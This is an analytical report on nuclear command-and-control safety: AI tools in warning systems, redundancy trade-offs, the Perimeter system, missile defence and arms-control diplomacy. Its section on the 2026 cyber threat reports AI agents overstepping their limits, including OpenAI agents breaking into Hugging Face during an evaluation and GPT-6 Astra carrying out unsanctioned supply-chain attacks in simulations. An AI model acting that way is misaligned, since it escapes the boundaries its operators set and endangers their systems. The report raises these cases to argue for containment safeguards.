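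| Carrying out critical missions | Jamming or a cyberattack stops an order from reaching the forces | Several kinds of link, at least one of which needs no satellite |
| Keeping forces survivable | AI-assisted surveillance finds mobile missiles or submarines | Movement, decoys and concealment |
| Preventing unauthorised actions | An intruder, or an AI tool, gains access to launch functions | Physical separation of AI tools from the launch system |

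### Losing functions gradually and visibly

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully when damage makes it lose functions gradually and its users can see what has been lost. The warning tool in the sample exercise instead hid the loss of its radar data by substituting its own estimates. A better tool would mark the radar data as missing and base its probability only on the satellite data. If the satellite data also stopped, it would give no probability.

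Officers then need a way to do the job without the software, such as telephoning the radar station, reading the raw data themselves and working from printed procedures. The telephone must run over a different network from the software, or both may fail together. Officers also lose these skills when the software nearly always works, so a command should schedule some shifts without it.

Keeping an old system running is another kind of fallback. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a recent case. In July 2025 the Space Force accepted a new ground control system for GPS satellites, although it did not meet a timekeeping requirement. The Space Force planned to let the old system handle timing during further tests. After more faults emerged, it cancelled the new system in April 2026. It still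 had the old one, which it now plans to improve.

A state can best protect its ability to send orders by using a mix of links that fail for different reasons. Satellites carry a lot of data quickly, but an enemy can jam or destroy them. Very-low-frequency radio carries little data, but it reaches submerged submarines without a satellite, and an aircraft can transmit it if an attack destroys the ground stations.

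### Proving that a message is genuine

Missile crews verify launch orders by checking codes, not the president's face or voice, so a convincing fake video should not be enough to launch a missile. Deepfakes are more dangerous before an order is given, when communication is less formal. An aide might take a call from someone who sounds like an allied prime minister, or a leader might see a fabricated broadcast in which a rival announces an attack.

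The aide can ask for a code word and then call back on a number from a printed list. To succeed, an impostor would need a good imitation, the code word and control of the second line. Allies have to set this up together, but it doesn't require an adversary's agreement.

Digital signatures protect written messages and recordings. The sender's device uses a secret key to calculate a string of characters from the message, and the recipient's device checks the string with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key, but not that the right person was holding the device or that the message is true.

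A large quantum computer could forge many of today's digital signatures and break the methods that most networks use to exchange encryption keys. Durkalec and colleagues expected the most powerful quantum computers to still be in early development in 2030, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has such a machine. This is a much greater risk for war plans that stay sensitive for decades than for codes that expire within a day.

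In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for encryption and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. The new methods have had less testing than the old ones. In 2022 researchers broke a different candidate for these standards, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A cautious state can protect each message with both an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

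Links whose two ends already share a secret key are in much less danger. The most effective general quantum attack known roughly halves the effective length of the key, so a 256-bit key would be about as strong as a 128-bit key is today. The problem is therefore probably greatest on newer networks that exchange keys automatically. Cortino and Murphy write that the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications onto "internet-like networks" that may not be proven in all the degraded conditions they would have to survive.

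### Separating AI tools from launch functions

An AI tool with no path to the launch system cannot launch anything, whatever goes wrong inside it. Engineers have to close several possible paths:

- The tool runs on its own computers. Sensor data come in through a one-way link, and results go only to a screen.
- The tool's accounts and passwords work on no other system.
- Contractors deliver updates to a test copy, and a separate team checks them before installation.
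- An officer who wants to act on a result enters the action by hand on a different computer.

Retyping information from one network into another is slow and causes errors, so staff under pressure may take shortcuts, such as carrying files between the networks on a memory stick. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on removable drives. A gap on a network diagram is therefore weak evidence that the networks are separate in practice, and a command should have testers try to cross it.

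Software that chooses the route for a presidential order, as General Neuman has proposed, is harder to separate because it could delay the order or send it down a dead link, even if it cannot read or change the message. A state could limit the damage by always sending a copy along a fixed route that the software does not control. The order would then have another way through if the software chose badly, and the software could still speed up delivery.

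A supplier's product can carry a fault across any barrier because the customer installs it on purpose. In September 2022, GAO made nine cybersecurity recommendations to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, including one to monitor subcontractors' cybersecurity more closely. The agency agreed with the recommendations, but GAO reported that as of May 2023 it had not fully carried out any of them.

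A state can check ordinary software by having two teams separately build the program from the same source code and compare the results, since an unexplained difference may reveal tampering. An AI model is harder to check because inspectors can't reliably work out its behaviour by reading the billions of numbers inside it. They can still confirm that the installed file is identical to the one they tested.

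### Why survivable forces reduce the pressure to launch

A leader who expects to lose most of the country's weapons in the next few minutes has a strong reason to launch them on an uncertain warning. Suppose a state keeps all 100 of its warheads in silos, and an enemy could destroy 90% of the warheads there. If the leader waits and the attack is real, 10 remain. If the state had moved 60 of the warheads to submarines that the enemy can't find, 64 would remain, 60 at sea and 4 in silos. The enemy would also have less to gain from attacking.

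AI could reverse this by making submarines or mobile missiles easier to find. Durkalec and colleagues point out that a desperate attacker might accept quite high error rates, because a strike guided by even a poor search could destroy a significant part of a small force. The defender can respond by moving its launchers more often, building decoys that look real to several kinds of sensor, and varying its patrol routes. It can test these methods by using its own AI to search for its forces.

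The communication links to the forces also have to survive. A president who expects to lose contact with the submarines may feel almost as much pressure to give an early order as one who expects to lose the submarines themselves.

### The cyber threat in 2026

AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this task length was doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models then improved faster than the revised estimate implied.

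AISI also tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, starting from an intruder's first access. The conditions favour the attacker, because the networks have no active defenders or defensive software and the models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. In the same report, AISI found that models anyone can download lagged the best ones by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months.

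In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its own routine cyber evaluations.

AISI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in weaken two assumptions that a defender might make, that skilled attacks will be rare because skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, and that an AI tool will stay inside the boundary its owner has set. In September 2026, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Barriers around an AI tool in a command centre therefore have to withstand the tool itself as well as an outside intruder. Neither the tests nor the break-in shows that anyone can penetrate NC3, because AISI uses simulated networks and Hugging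 Face is a commercial platform on the public internet.

A state can use the same abilities for defence by building a copy of its network and having a model attack it before each major software update. The test would need to run on isolated computers, because it would give the model a great deal of information about the network. A failed attack would show only that this model had not found a way in.

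### Programmes and audits

The United States is replacing its warning satellites, communications satellites and command aircraft at the same time. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate budget law, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The table combines CRS budget figures with the latest schedules from GAO and from Cortino and Murphy.

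| Programme | Purpose | Public cost figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, geosynchronous | Two missile-warning satellites in high orbit | Overrun of about $340 million on the sensor payload | First satellite finished in January 2026, four months late; launch no earlier than October |
| Next-Gen OPIR, polar | Two satellites to watch the north | Contract phases worth $2.2 billion and $1.89 billion | Launches planned for September 2028 and September 2030 |
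| Medium-orbit warning satellites, first group | Warning and tracking from a larger network | About $127 million for software | First launch moved from September 2026 to May 2027 |
| E-130J aircraft | Relaying orders to submarines | $1.2 billion requested for fiscal 2026 | Production decision about a year late |
| E-4C aircraft | Airborne command centre | $1.8 billion requested for fiscal 2026 | In service in the mid to late 2030s |
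| Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Hardened communications satellites | $1.3 billion requested for fiscal 2026 | In development |

The E-130J delay is probably tolerable because the Navy is extending the life of its current relay aircraft to fiscal 2038. The geosynchronous satellites have less margin, since GAO found no spare time in the schedule for either launch. The payload contractor found many anomalies in the flight software and had its testers work around the clock to avoid further delay. That may save time, but tired testers working to a fixed date could miss faults.

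Cybersecurity varies between programmes. The geosynchronous satellites went through four cybersecurity tests and a table-top exercise in 2025, and the programme office reported no significant findings. The polar programme does not plan to adopt "zero trust", under which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Its managers say they set their requirements before the standard existed and that other controls will give similar protection. The Pentagon wants all its IT organisations to adopt zero trust by 2027, but it was still promising separate guidance for weapon systems when GAO reported in July 2026.

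*10 U.S.C. § 499* also requires US military commanders to assess regularly whether nuclear command and control could operate through a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other threat they identify, and to recommend improvements. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a further audit on 12 January of whether the Pentagon is effectively reducing cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. The announcement is not evidence of a fault, and much of what the auditors find may stay secret.

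New equipment can also have vulnerabilities that the old equipment lacked. Homeland Security Today's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that, according to NNSA officials, today's warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Weapons that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. NC3 probably faces the same trade-off, because an obsolete computer is hard to repair but may also be hard to reach from outside. A government must eventually replace its 1980s equipment, but it can refuse to connect the replacement to other networks without a good reason.

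Divided responsibility has slowed repairs. An older GAO review, reported in *GAO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), found that the Air Force held 70% of the Pentagon's NC3 systems and understood the systems' short-term needs better than their long-term ones. The head of STRATCOM has been responsible for all of NC3 since 2018, but Cortino and Murphy consider this only a partial solution. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that the Pentagon was still working through recommendations from reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014 and of NC3 in 2015.

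### What other states have revealed

No other nuclear-armed state publishes audits in this detail, so outsiders rely on official statements and visible events. Russia's last older-generation warning satellites stopped working around the end of 2014, and Russia did not launch the first replacement until November 2015. In between, it depended on ground radars, which detect an attack later than satellites do, and had no second, independent kind of evidence to check them against.

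In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged one of those nuclear warning radars, at Armavir in southern Russia. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was fighting a conventional war. Warning centres therefore need procedures that do not treat the loss of a radar as a sign that a nuclear attack will follow.

China is building warning satellites and radars, and the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power say it is moving towards being able to launch on warning. Better sensors could help Chinese leaders dismiss a false alarm. But if China also keeps more missiles ready to fire, its leaders will have less time to find out that an alarm is false.

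### When a backup adds danger

An invented numerical example illustrates the conflict between "always" and "never". In it, each communication link has a 10% chance of failing when the president sends an order, and a 0.1% chance each year of delivering a false order that crews would believe. The links fail independently.

| Rule for accepting an order | A valid order fails | Crews accept a false order in a given year |
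|---|---|---|
| One link | 10% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three links | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.0003% |
| All three must agree | 27% | Almost zero |

With the same three links, the rule for accepting an order can favour either "always" or "never". Requiring two of the three to agree improves on a single link in both columns, but only if the links are independent. If shared software had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting all three, the risk of a false order under the two-of-three rule would be more than thirty times higher.

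A false order could arrive on any day, while a valid order can fail only when a president gives one. If a president had to give an order once in a thousand years, replacing one link with "any one of three" would add about twenty false orders for each valid order it saved. That calculation leaves out deterrence, the main reason for building the extra links. An enemy that doubts an order would get through may be more willing to attack.

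The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the wider argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. A backup adds another part, which may interact with the others in ways its designers did not expect.

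A B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. It had been circling the base there as a backup, so that if contact was lost, its crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed the warning radar. The conventional explosives in the weapons detonated on the sea ice without causing a nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the radar and a weapon had produced a nuclear explosion, the United States would have lost contact with the base and detected the blast at the same moment, and could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

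The false warning of June 1980 is a smaller example. To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the test messages falsely indicated an attack.

In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan applied the argument to guards at nuclear facilities and identified three ways in which adding more of them could backfire:

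- A common-mode error occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards, or when a new safeguard brings in the fault. An added guard might turn out to be a thief.
- Social shirking occurs when people check less carefully because they expect somebody else to check. An officer might trust a warning because software has reviewed it, while the software's designers accept a higher error rate because an officer will review it.
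- Overcompensation occurs when people who feel safer take more risks. A government with excellent new satellites might keep more missiles ready for immediate launch.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs at a real base. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn (2004) agreed that planners should account for how guards affect one another's performance. He saw the same problem in almost any system where managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

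Spreading weapons out can raise similar problems. A 2009 Arms Control Wonk post about a journalist's report on Pakistan's arsenal warned that keeping a kind of second arsenal outside the normal depots could create Sagan's problem. Dispersed weapons are harder to destroy in one attack, but more people have to guard and move them.

The main reply to Sagan comes from researchers on "high-reliability organisations". In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where crews repeat dangerous work thousands of times with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and the freedom of junior staff to act on what they see. For example, even a low-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

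Sagan conceded part of this, concluding that the military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted by the blogger Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). But a false alarm that ends without a launch may show either that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Sagan called this the "catch 22 of close calls", which a Hudson Institute paper discusses.

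The comparison with aircraft carriers is most convincing for tasks that nuclear crews repeat often, such as moving warheads or checking codes. It is much less convincing for judging whether an attack is real, because nobody has had a real case to learn from. AI will probably do more of that work, so Sagan's warning should carry more weight there. The warning doesn't justify removing every backup, but before adding one, a government should ask what it shares with the existing safeguards, what new fault it could introduce, and whether anyone will check less carefully because it is there.

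### When "always" weakens "never"

A government that fears decapitation can authorise military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the leader. President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders this authority in the late 1950s, and declassified documents show that versions of it continued under Kennedy and Johnson.

Delegating launch authority lets more people start a nuclear war and changes the kind of error a state has to guard against. A launch by a commander who lacks authority is unauthorised use. If the commander has delegated authority and launches in the mistaken belief that the capital has been destroyed, that is inadvertent use, and a lock that opens for any authorised person will not prevent it.

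Cyberattacks and jamming make it more dangerous to delegate launch authority in case contact with the capital is lost, because they can cut off the capital without destroying it. A state that delegates should at least require both evidence of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact on several independent links before the authority takes effect. Better still, it can strengthen the links and protect a legitimate successor, so that it has less need to delegate.

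Each British prime minister writes sealed letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, which they may open only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides in advance how to respond, but the submarine's officers have to judge whether the government has been destroyed. They have time to do this because their submarine is hidden and doesn't have to launch its missiles within minutes.

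The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, also known as the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described the sequence roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, including flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the high command.
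4. If it detects explosions and the high command is silent, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew can launch special rockets, which broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces as they fly over the country.

The United States once had a partial counterpart in the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which Cortino and Murphy describe as a missile-launched device for broadcasting launch codes. It gave commanders another way to send an order, but it didn't assess whether an attack had taken place.

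Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if the warning proved true and the leader died. Survivable forces provide the same benefit, and it is a serious argument for the system. However, Perimeter helps only if the leader trusts it enough to wait. Once on, it also adds a danger, because an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could meet both of its conditions without any enemy attack. A few officers in a bunker would then have to decide whether to launch, with almost no other information and no superior to ask.

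Those officers also make the nickname misleading. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but there is no public information on how much of it now runs automatically. Russia could lower the risk on its own by requiring several kinds of sensor to agree, switching the system off as soon as a crisis eases, and giving the crew an independent way to find out whether Moscow is still there. If it used AI to judge whether explosions had occurred, the crew would also need to see the sensor readings behind that judgement. North Korea's law on "automatic" retaliation raises the same problem with even less public information, because nobody outside the country knows whether such a crew exists.

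## How rivals and other states respond to one-sided measures

A rival can respond only to what it sees or suspects, so a secret repair to a faulty warning computer keeps its full benefit. A visible measure may prompt a response that adds to the benefit or cancels it. In the two-state model used earlier, B's misreading cancelled A's entire gain once it added 0.15 percentage points to the yearly risk of war.

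| Measure | What a rival can see | Response that adds to the benefit | Response that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review or software repair | Usually nothing | None | None, unless a leak exposes a weakness |
| Lower alert levels | Bombers without weapons aboard; much less in the case of silo missiles | It lowers its own alert | It plans to strike the slower force first |
| Hardened command posts | Tunnels, antennas, new aircraft | It gives up hope of killing the leadership | It concludes that the state is preparing to fight a nuclear war |
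| Missile defence | Interceptors, radars, tests | It gives up plans for small attacks | It builds more missiles or prepares to launch sooner |
| Civil defence | Shelters and drills | Probably none | It takes a drill in a crisis as a sign of attack |

Lower alert levels are the most reassuring of the visible measures, because a state planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to slow its own forces. The last three are ambiguous. A bunker that lets a leader wait out a doubtful warning would also let that leader run a long nuclear war, and a satellite photograph can't show which use is intended. Building shelters in a quiet year can help, because a rival may barely notice them. Evacuating a city during a crisis would alarm a rival, since a government about to strike first would also want its people out of the cities.

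### Golden Dome and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival less secure, and the rival's countermeasures can leave both worse off even if neither wants to attack. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a current example. The Pentagon designed the existing defence, 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, for a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Trump wants Golden Dome to protect American territory against missiles from any country, partly with interceptors in orbit, and in May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion. China and Russia called the programme deeply destabilising in a joint statement the same month, although the Kremlin's spokesman later said it was a sovereign matter for the United States.

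A defence that could never stop a full attack can still worry a rival. Suppose again that B has 100 warheads and A could destroy 90 of them in a first strike, but that A also has a defence that can stop 8. If B struck first, 92 warheads would get through, but if A struck first, only 2 of B's remaining 10 would. A may have no intention of attacking, but B has to plan for a first strike. B could build 80 more warheads, which would bring the number getting through back to 10 if A could still destroy 90 percent of the arsenal. Or it could prepare to launch on warning, which is cheaper but makes a false alarm in B's computers much more dangerous for A.

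Russia and China are both building up their nuclear forces, though not necessarily because of Golden Dome. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and other weapons designed to get around missile defences, and that China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. Both efforts began before Golden Dome was announced in 2025. Putin presented several of the Russian weapons in 2018 as an answer to earlier American defences and to Washington's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China has said much less about its reasons, which may have little to do with missile defence.

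Missile defence against a major power therefore fails the test of gain, because its value depends on the rival not building weapons that can get past it. It might pass the test if it had a narrower purpose, such as stopping a single missile launched by accident. The United States could limit the number of interceptors accordingly, but China would still have to trust it not to add more later.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

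Four announcements in 1991 and 1992, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, are the best evidence that a rival may reciprocate restraint. After the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, President George H. W. Bush began discussing with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, how to take advantage of a Soviet Union that no longer posed an immediate threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. He also wanted quick action on thousands of Soviet short-range weapons because several Soviet republics were trying to break away from Moscow.

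The table lists the pledges on short-range weapons, summarised in Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, and the main changes to long-range forces.

| Announcement | Short-range weapons | Long-range forces |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 27 September 1991 | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons; remove all from surface ships and attack submarines; cut gravity bombs by about two-thirds | Take bombers and some missiles off alert; cancel plans for mobile missiles with multiple warheads |
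| Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Largely the same | Cut to 5,000 warheads instead of the 6,000 that the new START treaty allowed; take 503 missiles off alert |
| Bush, 28 January 1992 | No major change | Stop at 20 B-2 bombers; cancel a new small missile |
| Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Repeat Gorbachev's pledge, with somewhat deeper cuts in air-launched weapons | Stop building the existing types of heavy bomber |

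Green Left's *Is Bush a convert to disarmament?*, a newspaper article from the time, reported that the United States would eliminate 1,740 artillery shells and 1,250 short-range missiles and put 1,850 naval weapons into storage. Forty of the 280 strategic bombers came off instant alert. A planning note in the *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, kept by one of Gorbachev's advisers, gives 2000 as the Soviet deadline for eliminating artillery shells and tactical missile warheads. It also lists a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 troops over five years.

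Washington and Moscow carried out much of what they had pledged. By July 1992 the United States had brought home its ground-launched tactical weapons and taken tactical weapons off its ships. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) reports that the total US stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut in so short a time in the country's history. By May 1992 Moscow had moved the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics to Russia, which dealt with Bush's most urgent worry.

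Nobody could check what happened to the Soviet warheads, because the initiatives included no inspections. Russian officials later said they had cut their short-range arsenal by three-quarters. American officials complained in 2004 that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and by American estimates it still has 1,000 to 2,000 such weapons. According to an American assessment from the time of the initiatives, published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, Gorbachev's 503 missiles included some that his forces had already deactivated.

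The initiatives were also less one-sided than Bush's speech made them seem. The National Security Archive (2016) finds that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. He also telephoned Gorbachev before the speech. Gorbachev was "somewhat cautious, but positive", as Koch puts it, and approved Bush's plan to express optimism publicly about the Soviet response. Bush therefore had good reason to expect a reply. The United States hardly needed the weapons it gave up, so it would have gained something even without a reply, but only Moscow could secure the Soviet weapons that worried Bush most.

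Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* concludes from this history that unilateral arms control turned out not to be an oxymoron. Two governments did make deep cuts without negotiating an agreement, but either might have cut less if the other had ignored it.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out a slower version of this method three decades earlier, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under his strategy, GRIT, a state announces small steps and keeps taking them for a while even without a reply. Osgood thought that each side in the Cold War would dismiss a single friendly gesture as a trick, so he designed rules to make such gestures harder to dismiss.

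The state carries out each step on the date it announced, and the rival must be able to verify it. The rival might gain a little by exploiting the step, but never enough to threaten the state's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it exploits the step, the state responds just firmly enough to restore the earlier position and then continues with the plan.

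In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union responded warmly, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. But talks on a ban were already under way, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev eight months before the speech, so one can't tell from this case how much the announcement contributed.

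In 1991, Bush announced one very large package instead of a series of small steps, and Gorbachev replied within eight days. A rival may not respond so quickly again. Both leaders were giving up weapons that had lost much of their purpose when the division of Europe ended, and American and Soviet inspectors had been visiting each other's missile bases for three years under an earlier treaty. Personality probably mattered too. In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early tested several explanations and found that they could not fully account for the initiatives without considering Bush himself and his willingness to take risks.

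Today China is expanding its arsenal, so a reply from Moscow alone might not satisfy Washington. The governments are also further apart. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, a senior Chinese official said in April 2026 that China had "no interest" in American proposals for strategic stability talks, and Russia's deputy foreign minister later said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking. The three presidents' promise of a dialogue in Shenzhen that November may have softened those positions, but it has not yet produced any cuts.

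Restraint in the use of AI would be especially hard to fit into Osgood's plan. A rival can count missiles on a bomber or watch a crew fill in a silo, but it can't see that a command centre has removed a model from its warning computers. A state that wants its rival to reciprocate will probably have to begin with hardware.

### The case for automating a threat

A state that keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons may also give up a way to frighten its opponents. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a leader could make a nuclear threat more believable by leaving a computer to carry it out. Using a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so the target may expect the leader to back out. A computer will not back out unless somebody has programmed it to. A driver in a game of chicken uses the same logic when he throws away his steering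 wheel so that only the other driver can swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he makes the final decision to launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

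| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Did it make an accident seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
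| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No; about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

The second study used milder wording, leaving out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the first study, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, so the threat seemed to have fewer drawbacks for Russia than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

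Only the first study supports the whole argument. The MPs were less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated, but they did not find the automated threat more believable, which was supposed to be why it worked. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

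Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which removed a difficulty that a real leader would face. In reality, NATO would struggle to find out whether Putin had kept a secret way to stop it, and he would have good reason to keep one. If automation raises the chance of NATO backing down from 50% to 59%, a genuine system still leaves a 41% chance that NATO crosses the line and the computer starts a nuclear war. A leader who had kept the decision could still hold back. Bluffing is therefore safest for the leader, but the more obvious this is to NATO, the less the announcement will deter it.

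A genuine system could also launch when nobody had crossed the line. If it relied on a single sensor that gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, as in the earlier examples, the chance of a mistaken launch during a 30-day crisis would be about 3%. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes a consensus, at least for now, among nuclear-armed powers that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit of automating retaliation.

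The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs an automatic system like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate if its leaders were killed, because new weapons leave a president so little time to respond. Submarines at sea and a protected successor meet much of that need without letting a computer decide whether to retaliate.

Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for an adversary that tries automation. Russia is the obvious candidate because, they note, it has made no public commitment to human control. They don't recommend automation themselves, and they regard the MPs' results as a sign that the incentive to adopt it is limited.

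### Publishing a review or keeping it secret

A safeguard works even in secret, unlike an automated threat, which is useless unless the other side knows about it. A government therefore has to ask whether publicizing a safeguard would add anything. In APLN's *Failsafe Reviews*, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, a Pakistani analyst, argues that fail-safe reviews could build confidence between states while arms control is stalled. He suggests that a Chinese review would somewhat ease American concern about China's secrecy, and that Beijing could act without suspecting an American attempt to contain it. But he also thinks that each state should be free to classify its findings. To reassure Washington at all, China would have to disclose at least that a review had taken place, and probably something about how reviewers conducted it.

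Berghofer cited France's published rules on nuclear security as proof that a government can be open without revealing secrets. Ahead of the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, she proposed that France and Britain publish papers on how they prevent accidental use. She also suggested classified briefings for NATO allies, which would be easier because allies are less likely to exploit the information. She admitted that Russia and China might not reciprocate.

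Rivals might not believe what a state publishes about the safety of its nuclear systems. A government with dangerous faults in those systems would also publish a reassuring summary, so a rival can learn very little from one. An admission of a fault is easier to believe, but it may help an attacker, and in a crisis it could make a rival fear that the state is about to lose control of its weapons.

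A government can avoid part of this problem by publishing faults it has already fixed. The faulty chip behind the American false warnings of June 1980 is a good example, because the story is embarrassing enough to be credible but is no longer useful to an enemy. Publishing fixed faults is riskier with AI, because a trick that worked on an old model may also work on its replacement.

### Human control at the 2026 review conference

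The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in New York gave governments a chance to turn separate national promises about AI into a common one. On 6 May 2026 its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, but several wanted it to cover decisions on nuclear use explicitly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters of some version of the language. Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary.

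Hassan Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the 21 May draft with an earlier one and found that "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" had replaced the passage on human control. The earlier draft had also called on the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the lowest feasible level of alert and to agree to exchange notifications and data. The 21 May draft called on them only to "explore voluntary measures".

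The conference never adopted even the weaker text. Viet decided not to put the final draft to it, largely because the United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. According to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The next conference is in 2031, when governments will probably have replaced most of the AI models they use today.

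Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The evidence is thin, since Russia is the only state they name as objecting to the wording, and four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had already made promises of their own. However, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that all five worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft, so the other four may not have minded losing this passage. Whatever their motives, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and China could still apply a stricter rule at home even if Russia blocked a joint text at the conference.

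### Whether risk reduction displaces disarmament

According to Opatowski, some states without nuclear weapons, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, have worried that risk reduction could become a distraction from disarmament or a substitute for it. Others, including Germany, Morocco and Spain, regard risk reduction as an interim measure that can prepare the ground for disarmament.

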